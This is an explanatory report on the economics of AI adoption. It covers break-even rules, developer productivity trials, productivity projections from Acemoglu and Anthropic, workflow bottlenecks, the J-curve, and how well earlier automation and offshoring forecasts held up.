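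Svanberg and colleagues (2024) did this kind of calculation for computer vision, software that interprets images. They found 414 O\*NET tasks that vision systems could take over in some way, asked people who do those tasks how accurate a system would have to be, and estimated the cost of building one. They compared that cost with the wages an employer would save. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* summarizes their work.

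Inspecting ingredients is about 6% of a baker's work. A bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 could save about $14,000 a year by automating this task, far less than a suitable system would cost. An industrial bakery might save enough to justify the system.

Across the economy, 36% of jobs had at least one task that computer vision could do, but only 8% had one that was worth automating. Measured by pay, 23% of the work that computer vision could do was worth automating. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its own vision work. If suppliers instead sold each system to a whole industry at competitive prices, the 23% would rise to as much as 88%. In the report's notation, average $v$ for this work would rise from 0.23 to as much as 0.88, with $c$ unchanged.

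These shares would turn a 22-point gross gap into a net gap of 5 to 19 points. The calculation only illustrates how much scale matters, because language models have different costs from the vision systems Svanberg and colleagues studied. Each of those vision systems needs its own training images and often its own training run. An office can adapt a language model with written instructions and a few examples, and the companies that make these models already sell them to every industry. That removes much of the fixed cost that kept $v$ at 0.23.

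Other costs remain, such as connecting a model to each restaurant's own booking system. Running costs have also become more important, because agents can be expensive every time they do a long task, whereas a vision system costs little to run once built. The study counts only savings on wages for work of equal quality, so it leaves out systems worth having because they do the work better or do more of it.

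Integration is often harder in an old organization than in a demonstration. In the talk that Microsoft recorded, Scott said he builds many prototypes from scratch with no constraints, while most products companies want are highly constrained. A new program may have to work with a 20-year-old database, restrict who can see which records, and keep logs that auditors accept. These requirements raise $F$ for the first task, and continuing to meet them can raise $K$ for every later one.

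Laws can make AI less worthwhile even where they allow it. A requirement that a licensed professional sign off on every item sets a minimum for $K$, so a cheaper or better model doesn't help much. Liability rules can also raise $L$, which makes offices check more carefully.

### What trials with software developers found

The break-even rule assumes that people know $p$ and $K$. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a trial by METR, suggests that even experts can misjudge them badly. METR recruited 16 developers, who supplied 246 tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. Most of those who used it worked in Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and chose Claude 3.5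 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The tasks took about two hours on average. Developers were paid $150 an hour and reported their own working time, including any changes they made after another developer reviewed the code. The effect of AI was

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1$$

so a negative number means that AI saved time. The developers expected −24%. After the study they believed AI had given them −20%. The measured result was +19%, with a 95% interval from +2% to +39%. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted savings of almost 40%.

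The developers could have ignored the AI whenever they thought it wouldn't help. If they had judged that correctly, they would have lost hardly any time. So besides failing to use AI where it would help, people also use it for work they would do better without it. The net gap leaves out this second kind of mistake.

The setting also made it hard for AI to be worth using. People who know a project well finish tasks quickly, which lowers $H$. If a task costs $50 instead of $100, the simple threshold rises from 35% to 70%. The projects also had high standards for new code, so developers may have had to do more checking and repair.

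METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and over 800 tasks. AI changed completion times by an estimated −18% for ten developers from the first trial (interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the 47 new recruits (interval −15% to +9%). *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the results and found a time saving of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, so developers had some idea of where AI helps.

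METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others declined to take part, and METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. The trial therefore probably missed the people and tasks that benefit most from AI. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to tell how long a task had taken.

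*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review, says the second trial left the estimate for the original developers essentially unchanged. That looks like a misreading of the minus sign, because the estimate went from 19% slower to 18% faster.

METR's latest trial, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the problem of people refusing to work without AI by giving it to everyone. Participants had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning models run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. Because the pilot has no group without AI, it can't show whether using AI is worthwhile, but it does show that the older model limited its users' progress on this task.

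Other evidence suggests large gains but is weaker. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers from an eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic that researchers' output more than doubled. That assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Epoch AI points out, about its own analysis of AI-assisted code, that engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. The time it would take to reproduce the AI-assisted code by hand is therefore an upper limit on the time AI saved.

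*Vibe Coding* also reports data from Faros AI, a company that tracks software work, on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster than the gains. In terms of the rule, $K$ rose and more failures went undetected. A developer who writes code with AI saves time, but one colleague has to review the code and another may have to fix it, so delegation can help the developer and still lose money for the company.

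### Whether there is enough computing power

Each use of AI might be worth its cost at today's prices even if the world couldn't supply all of them at once. Applying AI to another 22% of US working time would cover about 63 billion hours a year, assuming 160 million workers at 1,800 hours each. If the model cost $2.50 per hour, the total would be around $160 billion a year, less than 2% of the value that Chopra and colleagues put on the whole US labor market.

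At the median OpenAI researcher's rate of $2,400 a day, or $300 an hour, the bill would be about $19 trillion. That is well over half of US GDP, and no plausible number of data centers could provide that much computation soon. List prices exceed the cost of computing, and few jobs would need as many parallel agents as a researcher uses. But the two figures differ by a factor of 120, so whether there is enough capacity depends mostly on how much computation an hour of ordinary work takes. Thompson assumes it takes a lot when arguing that agents will use all the data centers now under construction.

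A shortage would raise $A$, the price of an attempt. If it rose from $5 to $50, the simple threshold would go from 35% to 80%, and the cheapest and least reliable uses would stop first. An estimate of the net gap at current prices would therefore be too high if many offices tried to close the gap at once.

### Three explanations for the gap

If much of the unused capability would be worth using, why don't people use it? OpenAI and Mollick emphasize that people haven't yet learned what the models can do. Another explanation is that models lack the reliability or background knowledge that real work requires, and that tests don't reveal this. A third is that organizations have to change how they work before the gains are worth much.

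The answer affects how much of the stock exists at all. Skills can spread without a new model, so a gap due to ignorance could close fairly quickly. If models are less reliable at work than in tests, part of the supposed overhang is a measurement error in $c$. Reorganization would make the gain real but slow, and companies might pay for years before they saw it. (Economists call the resulting dip and recovery in measured productivity a J-curve.)

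There is decent evidence that learning matters. Many workers don't use AI for tasks that their colleagues in the same occupation use it for, and some subscribers use it far more than ordinary subscribers to the same plan. But jobs also differ within an occupation, and more use isn't always better, as the first METR trial showed. Average hours of use among people who use AI for work have also stayed flat, though they should have risen with experience if learning were the main obstacle. And ChatGPT Enterprise use sped up for old and new customers at the same time.

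The strongest evidence for limits in the models comes from OpenAI, where agents fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers delegate to them. These researchers are expert users who choose which tasks to delegate, so a lack of user skill is unlikely to explain the failures.

For METR's November update, researchers asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. However, there were only a few such tasks, and Faisal reports that Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on test design, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year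 earlier.

The Faros data fit the third explanation, because faster coding doesn't help much if finished code waits for review. They also fit the second, since AI may write code with more bugs. Comparing changes of equal quality could separate the two. If good changes also wait longer, the organization has too few reviewers or poor procedures. If only faulty changes wait longer, the problem is the bugs in the model's code.

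Either learning or reorganization could explain the few highly productive teams that Mollick hears about. Comparing young and old firms in the same industry would help distinguish between the two. If their staff had similar skills and used the same models, but the young firms got much more from AI, old procedures would be the most likely cause of the difference.

A randomized trial could compare all three explanations. An insurer with many similar claims offices could give them the same model, then train the staff in some offices, connect the model to past cases and internal rules in others, and let others change who checks what. Some offices should get two or three of these changes together, because training may be useless until the model has access to the files. The insurer would then count correct claims settled per paid hour, including time spent checking and correcting work. If training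 alone produced most of the gain, OpenAI and Mollick would be right about that kind of work. If none of the changes helped until a better model came out, the earlier model probably lacked the capability.

In software development, the limits of the models and of the organizations using them seem to explain more of the gap than ignorance does, because so many developers already use AI heavily. Ignorance probably explains more of the gap in other office jobs, where fewer people have tried AI on most of their tasks, but there are no comparable trials to confirm this.

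## What would the unused capability add to economic output?

If employers used today's models wherever doing so was profitable, US output per hour might rise by between 1% and 10%, as a one-time gain. This range is a rough calculation from the net gap of 5 to 19 points suggested above. Published projections vary even more, and most cover all use of AI, including use that has already begun. One well-known calculation implies about 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year for ten years, while versions of Anthropic's estimate range from 0.6 to about 5 points a year.

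### From a share of tasks to a share of output

Economists usually make the conversion with Hulten's theorem. If a task gets cheaper, productivity across the economy rises by roughly the task's share of GDP times the saving:

$$\Delta \text{TFP} \approx \sum_i s_i \, g_i$$

Here $s_i$ is spending on task $i$ as a share of GDP, and $g_i$ is the fraction by which AI cuts the task's cost. Total factor productivity (TFP) is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labor and capital. If routine letters cost 1% of GDP and AI makes them 30% cheaper, the economy can write the same letters and have 0.3% of its resources left for something else. The theorem works best for small savings and doesn't apply to work that nobody did before.

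The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu applied it to AI in a paper that first circulated in 2024. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, needs only three inputs:

- Tasks worth about 20% of the economy are exposed to AI, according to the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues.
- About 23% of that work would be worth automating within ten years, a share borrowed from the computer vision study by Svanberg and colleagues.
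- AI cuts labor costs on those tasks by 27%, the average from two early experiments on writing and customer service. Labor is a little over half of total costs, so total costs fall by about 14.4%.

$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.144 \approx 0.0066$$

Acemoglu estimates a gain of about 0.7% over a decade. He suspects that even this is too high, because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn.

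All three inputs are early evidence. The exposure ratings describe a text-only model from 2023, the 23% comes from a different technology, and the experiments used chatbots now several generations old. Newer studies provide replacements, some of which change the answer a lot.

| Input changed | From | To | Gain in TFP over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.7% |
| Exposed share | 20% | 30%, from the unfitted 2026 ratings | 1.0% |
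| Share worth automating | 23% | 88%, if suppliers serve whole industries | 2.5% |
| Labor saving | 27% | 6%, from the reanalysis of METR's second developer trial | 0.15% |
| Labor saving | 27% | 80%, from Claude's own estimates | 2.0% |
| All three at their highest | | 30%, 88% and 80% | 11% |

No single change raises the estimate above 3%, but the inputs are multiplied together, so using optimistic values for three of them raises it about 17-fold. The 23% looks like the weakest of Acemoglu's inputs, since language models already come from suppliers that serve every industry. The 80% is the weakest of the replacement values, for reasons given below.

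Acemoglu's sum covers every exposed task, including those for which people already use AI. Multiplying the net gap by the average saving gives the share of working hours that the unused part alone would free. A net gap of 5 points with a 27% saving would free 1.4% of working hours. A net gap of 19 points, with AI halving the time each task takes, would free 9.5%, and output per hour would rise by $1/0.905 - 1$, or about 10%. This assumes that employers find equally valuable work for the freed hours and buy whatever equipment that work needs.

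### What Claude's time estimates imply

Tamkin and McCrory (2025), in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, used 100,000 conversations instead of ratings. They had Claude estimate how long each task would take a professional without AI and how long the user actually spent. Claude's estimates imply that the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and that AI cut this by 80%. At the extreme, users developed teaching material in 11 minutes that Claude estimated would otherwise take four and a half hours.

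They then weighted each task by its share of working time, which Claude also estimated, and by the occupation's share of US pay. They counted tasks that were not in the sample as unchanged. If every worker started using AI on the sampled tasks over ten years, with no improvement in the models, labor productivity (output per hour) would grow by an extra 1.8% a year. Anthropic converts this to 1.1% a year for TFP, or about 11% over the decade, which is about 16 times Acemoglu's figure.

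Most of the difference comes from the gain per task. The formula uses the logarithm of the speed-up, and for a task that drops from 90 minutes to 18 this is

$$\ln\frac{90}{18} = \ln 5 \approx 1.61$$

If every affected task had this average gain, those tasks would have to make up about 11% of US pay (0.18/1.61) to add 1.8% a year for ten years. Acemoglu's equivalent share is 4.6% (20% × 23%). The share is therefore about 2.4 times Acemoglu's, but the gain per task is about six times his.

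The time savings are probably too high. Claude's estimates are based only on the chat, so they can miss time people spend afterwards checking the answer, fixing it or starting again. The gain per task is a logarithm, which is very sensitive to those missing minutes. If each 90-minute task needed 20 more minutes of work outside the chat, the time with AI would rise to 38 minutes, the gain per task would fall from 1.61 to 0.86, and the 1.8% would fall to about 1.0%. Randomized trials that timed people's work have mostly found savings of between 14% and 56%, and at least one found that people took longer with AI.

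Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks with tracked hours. Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates, which is respectable given that Claude saw only each task's title and description. But rank correlation measures how well Claude orders tasks by length, not whether its average estimate is right, and in this test it tended to overestimate. The test also covered only how long tasks take without AI.

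People also choose which tasks to bring to Claude. An accountant may use it only for the three reconciliations in ten that suit a chatbot, but the calculation applies the time saving to all ten. And some users would never have spent 90 minutes on the task without Claude, so they got something useful but didn't save 90 minutes.

### Failed tasks and slow ones

In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) redid the calculation with a million conversations and tried two corrections. One multiplied each task's gain by Claude's success rate, as judged by Claude. This lowered the projection from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2, or to 1.0 with data from businesses that connect their own software to Claude.

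The correction is too small because it ignores the time lost when an attempt fails. Suppose two thirds of attempts succeed, and the person does the whole task by hand after each failure. A 90-minute task then takes an average of 48 minutes, which is 18 minutes for the attempt with AI plus a third of 90. By the same formula, the projection would fall to about 0.7 points rather than 1.2.

The other correction deals with tasks that AI doesn't speed up. It combines the speed-ups $a_i$ within an occupation, weighted by the share of working time $t_i$, as

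$$A = \Big(\sum_i t_i \, a_i^{\rho}\Big)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. A home inspector who spends 20% of her time on reports, and now writes them five times as fast, shows what is at stake:

- With $\sigma = 1$, the original assumption, her output rises by 38%. She still spends a fifth of her time on reports and writes five times as many, but she visits no more houses.
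- With $\sigma = 0.5$, it rises by 19%. She would get the same result by writing one report per house, as before, and inspecting more houses in the time she saves.
- With $\sigma = 1.5$, it rises by 49%, which requires clients to value extra reports even more as a replacement for inspections.

The 19% estimate is the most believable of these, and the same is probably true of most jobs. For the whole economy, setting $\sigma = 0.5$ lowers the projection to between 0.7 and 0.9 points a year.

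| Projection | Extra growth in output per hour, points a year for ten years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu, converted from TFP | About 0.1 |
| Anthropic, original method | 1.8 |
| Anthropic, allowing for failures | 1.0–1.2 |
| Anthropic, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 0.7–0.9 |
| Anthropic, $\sigma = 0.5$ and allowing for failures | 0.6–0.8 |
| Anthropic, $\sigma = 1.5$ | 2.2–2.6 |
| Anthropic, original method with rare tasks included | About 5 |

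The last row comes from a footnote. Anthropic normally counts a task only if it appears at least 200 times in the million conversations. Counting every task that appears at least 15 times raises the projection to about 5 points a year. Anthropic chose the cutoff of 200 because it reproduces the earlier result, so the two studies' agreement on 1.8 is not independent confirmation. The choice of cutoff changes the projection more than either correction does, and no cutoff is obviously right.

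### When one task holds up the others

All of these estimates start from separate tasks. But one badly done task often spoils a whole job, just as a faulty rubber seal, an O-ring, destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models such a job by multiplying the quality of its tasks together.

Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains the model step by step. A worker divides a fixed number of hours among $n$ tasks, and the quality of each is proportional to the time it gets. An employer then automates $k$ of them at quality $\theta$, and the worker spreads the freed time over the rest. If each task had a quality of 1 before, output changes from 1 to

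$$Y = \theta^k \left(\frac{n}{n-k}\right)^{n-k}$$

With four tasks and one automated, $Y$ is about $2.37\,\theta$. Output rises if the machine's quality is above 0.42, less than half the worker's quality on that task, because the worker does the other three tasks better. If the machine's quality is only 0.3, output falls by 29%, even though automation frees a quarter of the worker's time.

The remaining human tasks can therefore limit the gain or magnify it. The size of the magnification comes largely from the formula, which implies that doubling a worker's hours would raise output 16-fold. That doesn't happen in real jobs, because extra time improves most work only up to a point.

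The model also shows how testing tasks one at a time can mislead an employer. Suppose the machine matches the worker's old quality and costs 1.4 units of output per task. Automating one task adds 1.37 units, so it loses money. Automating a second adds 1.63, so the two together make a profit. An employer that tried AI on either task alone would conclude that automation is unprofitable, and a study that measured $v$ task by task would miss this part of the net gap. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that firms may have to automate a bundle of tasks at once, even if the technology improves smoothly.

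*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) argues that gains also depend on how the exposed tasks are arranged in a workflow, not only on how many there are. If AI can do three consecutive steps out of six, a person may only have to check the output of the last one. If the three steps alternate with human steps, each may need its own check. At the $30 per check used earlier, checking would then cost $90 instead of $30 for the same exposed share.

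Software companies provide the best evidence of such a bottleneck. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) tracked 718 firms through records of their code, project tickets and calendars. It compared firms that adopted AI early with firms that adopted later or not at all, assuming the groups would otherwise have developed alike. Coding agents raised lines of code by 30% and submissions for review by 23%. But the number of finished tickets and projects did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent more code back for revision.

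The 12% ceiling could be explained without bottlenecks, because coding is only part of a programmer's job. By Claude's estimate, programmers spend 38% of their time writing, maintaining, analyzing and rewriting code. If all of that went 30% faster and they spread the saved time over the whole job, output would rise by just under 10%. The slower reviews are better evidence of bottlenecks, because Chen and Stratton observed them directly. They also mean that treating a 30% rise in code as a 30% rise in output overstates the gain by a factor of at least two and a half.

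### Competence and coordination

Bottlenecks between workers may matter as much as those within a job. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, distinguishes competence, or how well someone does tasks such as coding or writing, from coordination, or how well they work with others. Coordination determines how large an organization can grow before meetings and misunderstandings cancel out the benefit of extra staff.

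One of their examples suggests why AI that beats most people on tests might change little. A coder has a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the reverse. Competence in the example is the harmonic mean of the two skills, which gives heavy weight to the weaker one, so each person alone scores 1.8. A team with equal numbers of both averages 5 on each skill and scores 5. An AI with a skill of 3 at both tasks would score 3, which is higher than each person's score but lower than the team's.

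Coordination works differently. In the example, the best size for a firm is

$$m^* = \frac{1.75}{1-y} - 1$$

where $y$ is the average coordination of its members. At 0.75 the best size is six workers, at 0.95 it is 34 and at 0.99 it is 174. Doubling everyone's competence doubles output per worker but leaves the best size alone. Once $y$ passes 1, output per worker keeps rising with size, and where demand is large enough, one giant AI firm takes over the market.

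Imas and colleagues think current AI is far below that threshold. They cite studies in which multi-agent systems failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, and in which adding agents lowered performance on step-by-step planning by 39% to 70%. If they are right, today's unused capability is mainly competence. It could make existing firms leaner and cheaper to run, but the larger transformation would need abilities that models don't yet have.

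This is only a possible explanation. The paper describes the formula behind the example as a little ad hoc, and nobody has measured $y$ for a real firm or a group of agents. A sharp threshold at 1 also depends on leaving out things that large firms run short of, such as land, energy and permission from regulators.

### Output that statistics miss

Some of the gain might never show up in GDP. SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output* is named after valuable work that national accounts miss or distort. Some of this work replaces human work. If people draft their own wills with AI for 50 cents instead of paying a lawyer $150, recorded spending on legal services falls. Because statisticians have no count of wills, they may record this as a drop in output. The rest is new work. When AI cuts the cost of a literature review from $2,000 to $2, people run one before every project, and the accounts record only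 the $2 spent on each.

GDP doesn't separately count what businesses buy from each other as inputs, because the price of the final product already includes it. So GDP wouldn't fall by $9,990 when a firm replaces a $10,000 personnel service with $10 of AI, as SemiAnalysis claims in one example. The supplier's contribution falls by $10,000, the buyer's rises by $9,990 and the AI company's rises by about $10, so the total stays the same. GDP does fall when households use AI instead of buying a service, such as having a will written.

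New work is also easy to overvalue. Someone who runs a hundred literature reviews at $2 each hasn't produced $200,000 of output, because they would not have paid $2,000 for each one. Each review is worth somewhere between $2 and $2,000, and most are probably near the low end of that range. SemiAnalysis's headline figure of $1.5 trillion is the labor cost of tasks that current AI could plausibly take over or assist with, not an estimate of missing output.

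### The J-curve and the electric factory

Even gains that the statistics can record may arrive late. In 2021 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described the productivity J-curve, in which a major new technology first lowers measured productivity and then raises it, because statisticians don't count some of the investment it involves.

Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce 100 units a year. The firm moves five of them from their usual work to reorganizing it around AI, and recorded output drops to 95 units with the same staff. The five have developed a better way of working, which is valuable but isn't counted as output. When they return to their usual work, the firm makes 110 units a year. Recorded productivity first falls by 5% and then rises by 16%, although the true improvement is 10%.

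Electricity is the usual precedent. In steam-powered factories, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft that drove every machine by belt. Many owners first replaced the engine with one large electric motor and kept the shaft, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange machines in the order of the work, in lighter, single-story buildings. Edison opened his first commercial power stations in 1882, but American manufacturing productivity didn't surge until the 1920s. For much of that time, factories had a deployment overhang, because the motors were already on sale.

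Offices can probably change faster than that, because they don't have to wait for an old building to wear out, as factory owners did. An insurer can change who approves a claim within weeks. In a magazine commentary, Stephen Messer predicts that AI will take five to eight years to show up in productivity data, compared with about fifteen for computers (Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*). His company sells AI to businesses, so he has an interest in this forecast.

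The J-curve can also be the wrong explanation for flat productivity. Productivity would be flat early in a J-curve, but it would also be flat if AI weren't very useful. To tell these apart, researchers would have to measure the hidden investment, for example by counting the hours that staff spend on training, connecting systems and redesigning procedures. If those hours are few, researchers should expect only a small rise later.

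### Measured productivity in late 2026

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That growth rate matches the average since 1947 and is slightly above the 1.8% average since 2019. It is at the low end of the past two years' range, so there is no sign of acceleration.

If AI were already adding the full projected amount each year to growth of 1.8%, total growth would be 3.6% under Anthropic's original projection, 2.4% under its lowest revised one and 1.9% under Acemoglu's. The measured 2.1% is hard to reconcile with the first figure but doesn't distinguish between the other two, because growth in a single year can easily vary by half a percentage point for reasons unrelated to AI.

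The full effect shouldn't be visible yet either. Workers estimated in spring 2026 that AI saved them 2.2% of their hours. Even if all of that time had gone into extra output, it would have added only about 0.6 points a year to output growth since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The real contribution is probably smaller, since some people will have spent the time on breaks or on polishing work that was already good enough.

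Jason Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, sees early signs of a small productivity gain from AI but calls the evidence debatable, according to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026). He is more confident that data center construction and rising share prices have supported demand. That spending raises GDP whether or not anyone uses the computers well, so strong GDP growth in 2026 is not evidence that the overhang is shrinking.

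## How well have these estimates predicted adoption and its effects?

Estimates of what a technology could do have predicted fairly well which work people will use it for, but they have been much worse at predicting how much people will use it, how soon, or what will happen to jobs. Two older forecasts, one about moving jobs abroad and one about automation, can now be checked against ten years or more of outcomes. The AI exposure ratings are less than four years old, but that is long enough to test some of what people infer from them.

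### Jobs that could move abroad

In *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (2007), the economist Alan Blinder scored 817 US occupations by how easily someone in another country could do the work. Data entry scored 100, the maximum, because a worker can deliver it electronically from anywhere. Judges and farmers scored 25 or less because they must work in a particular place or meet people in person. Blinder concluded that 22% to 29% of US jobs were potentially offshorable, or would be within a decade or two, but wrote that he was not estimating how many would actually leave.

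*Overboard on Offshore Fears* (Ozimek, 2019) compared the offshorability scores of 414 occupations with their job growth over the following decade and found no relationship. Of the 26 occupations in Blinder's most offshorable group for which Ozimek had data, 15 grew and 11 shrank, according to press coverage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019). Together, these occupations lost fewer than 200,000 jobs in ten years, while Blinder's estimate covered more than 30 million jobs.

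The scores did predict which occupations would have the largest increases in the share of people working from home. Blinder had correctly identified work that doesn't need to happen in a particular building, but employers mostly let Americans do it at home rather than moving it abroad.

Job growth is an imperfect check on offshoring, because an occupation can grow in the United States even as employers send some of its work to India. Blinder's two-decade period also isn't quite over. Still, the 22% to 29% would have been a very inaccurate forecast of job losses.

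More careful ratings wouldn't have made offshorability a better predictor of what happened to workers. *Alternative measures of offshorability* compares workers' own answers in a household survey with the judgments of professional coders. Every measure put the share of offshorable jobs at roughly 25%, and the three best agreed with each other 70% to 80% of the time. But offshorability had no systematic effect on wages or on the chance of being laid off. AI exposure indexes also agree closely about which occupations are exposed, but that agreement is equally weak evidence about what will happen to those occupations.

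### The 47% at risk of automation

In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation within a decade or two. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, explain how they got there:

1. Frey, Osborne and a group of machine learning experts labeled 70 occupations as fully automatable or not. They said yes to 37.
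2. A statistical model related those labels to nine job characteristics, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion.
3. The model then gave all 702 occupations a probability of automation, and Frey and Osborne counted those at 0.7 or above as high risk.

The whole estimate depends on the 70 labels, and some look wrong. The experts labeled accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although the job includes interviewing staff and advising on financial systems. They also had to assume that the necessary data were available, but collecting information is a large part of many of these jobs.

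Later researchers who allowed for differences between tasks within an occupation got much lower numbers. Broecke cites an estimate of 14% of jobs at high risk across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

Frey and Osborne, like Blinder, said they were not estimating how many jobs employers would automate, so a fair test is whether high-risk occupations did worse than others. They did slightly worse. *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation*, an OECD study of 21 countries, reports that employment over about a decade grew by 6% in high-risk jobs and 18% in low-risk ones, which left about 10% fewer high-risk jobs than if they had kept pace. But the OECD also found that countries with more high-risk jobs in 2012 had faster employment growth afterwards, so the ratings did not predict which countries would lose work.

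Frey and Osborne's risk scores were poor predictors of job changes in individual occupations. According to ITIF (2022), a think tank critical of the forecast, the number of insurance underwriters, one of the highest-risk occupations, grew by 16.4% between 2013 and the end of 2021, while the number of recreational therapists, the lowest-risk occupation, fell by 8.9%. ITIF puts the correlation between risk and job loss at 0.26, which would mean that the scores account for about 7% of the variation in job loss between occupations. Coelli and Borland found that the scores added nothing to predictions of job changes from 2013 to 2018 once they had sorted jobs by whether the work was routine and whether it was manual, as economists already did.

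*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) compares Frey and Osborne's forecast and a newer measure with US employment from 2019 to 2024. Occupations with high or moderate Frey and Osborne risk again did worse than low-risk ones. Occupations that scored high on the newer measure, which Tomlinson and colleagues based on Copilot conversations, gained both jobs and pay. These results are weak evidence about generative AI, because the pandemic dominated the first half of the period and ChatGPT wasn't released until late 2022. The Copilot conversations also date from 2024, so that measure was not a forecast.

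### What the 97% shows

For AI, researchers can check the ratings against records of use. Anthropic found that 97% of Claude use was in categories rated feasible in 2023. This could be due to chance only if nearly all tasks had been rated feasible, and they weren't.

| 2023 rating | Share of all O\*NET tasks | Share of observed Claude use |
|---|---|---|
| A model alone could halve the time | 14–15% | 68% |
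| A model with added software could | 32–42% | 29% |
| Neither | 44–53% | 3% |

Tasks in the top category get more than four times as much use as they would if use were spread evenly across all tasks. The ratings predicted use well, even though people and GPT-4 made them before almost anyone used these models at work.

But the 97% is the chance that a task is feasible, given that people use Claude for it. Estimating future adoption requires the chance that people will use AI for a task, given that it is feasible. Only 7.6% of tasks, all of them rated feasible, have an observed exposure above zero. Since 47% to 56% of tasks are rated feasible, only about 14% to 16% of feasible tasks had enough use to count.

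The 97% would also stay the same if people used Claude ten times as much for the same mix of tasks. It can't show whether people have yet to try AI on the remaining feasible tasks or have tried it and given up.

### Which countries use AI most

Comparisons between countries are a harder test, because they include places where hardly anyone uses AI. Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, estimated exposure for 141 countries. Their occupational scores come from the International Labour Organization, whose researchers asked 1,640 workers to judge 2,861 tasks, had experts review the answers, and trained a model to extend them to other tasks. A country's exposure is the average score of its occupations, weighted by how many people work in each:

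$$n = \frac{\sum_j c_j e_j}{\sum_j c_j}$$

where $c_j$ is the number of workers in occupation $j$ and $e_j$ is its score. Exposure runs from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg.

Murugan and colleagues then compared exposure with figures from three AI companies. Exposure explained 77% of the differences between countries in Claude use per person, 81% in ChatGPT rankings, and 61% in Microsoft's estimates of how many people use generative AI.

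National income alone explains 84% of the differences in Claude use between countries, more than exposure does. The share of white-collar workers explains 91% of the variation in exposure. Adding exposure to a model that already includes income and white-collar share barely improves the predictions. Exposure may therefore predict use mainly because rich countries have many office workers, as well as good internet connections and people who can afford subscriptions.

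The size of the differences is more revealing than the correlations. The United States has an exposure of 0.323 and India 0.217, a ratio of about 1.5. If people everywhere used AI for the same fraction of the work it could help with, Americans would use it about 1.5 times as much per worker. The fitted relationship implies that Americans of working age use Claude about 13 times as much. For a given amount of exposed work, that is roughly nine times more use in the United States, so India would have much more unused capability relative to its exposed work. (Indians may use other AI products more, which would shrink the difference.)

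Exposure also does not predict use within countries. Women are more exposed than men in 126 of the 138 countries with reliable data, largely because more of them work in office and sales jobs. But Murugan and colleagues cite studies showing that women are less likely to adopt AI for work.

The estimates also suggest that AI could affect countries where few people use it. Money that workers abroad send home equals 48% of Tajikistan's GDP, and most of it comes from Russia, which is considerably more exposed to AI. If AI reduced the demand for labor in Russia, families in Tajikistan would lose income. This is plausible, but the paper calculates only exposure and doesn't test whether incomes have changed.

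*The Delegation Divide*, from October 2026, takes a similar approach but rates what AI agents can do. Two Claude raters put each task at one of four levels, from no meaningful role for an agent to full delegation, where a person only assigns the task and accepts the result. Across 146 countries, weighted by employment, 35.2% of task time was at least partly delegable, but only 2.5% was fully delegable. The at least partly delegable share was 48.7% in high-income countries and 22.5% in low-income ones, where more people do work that agents can't, such as farming and building houses.

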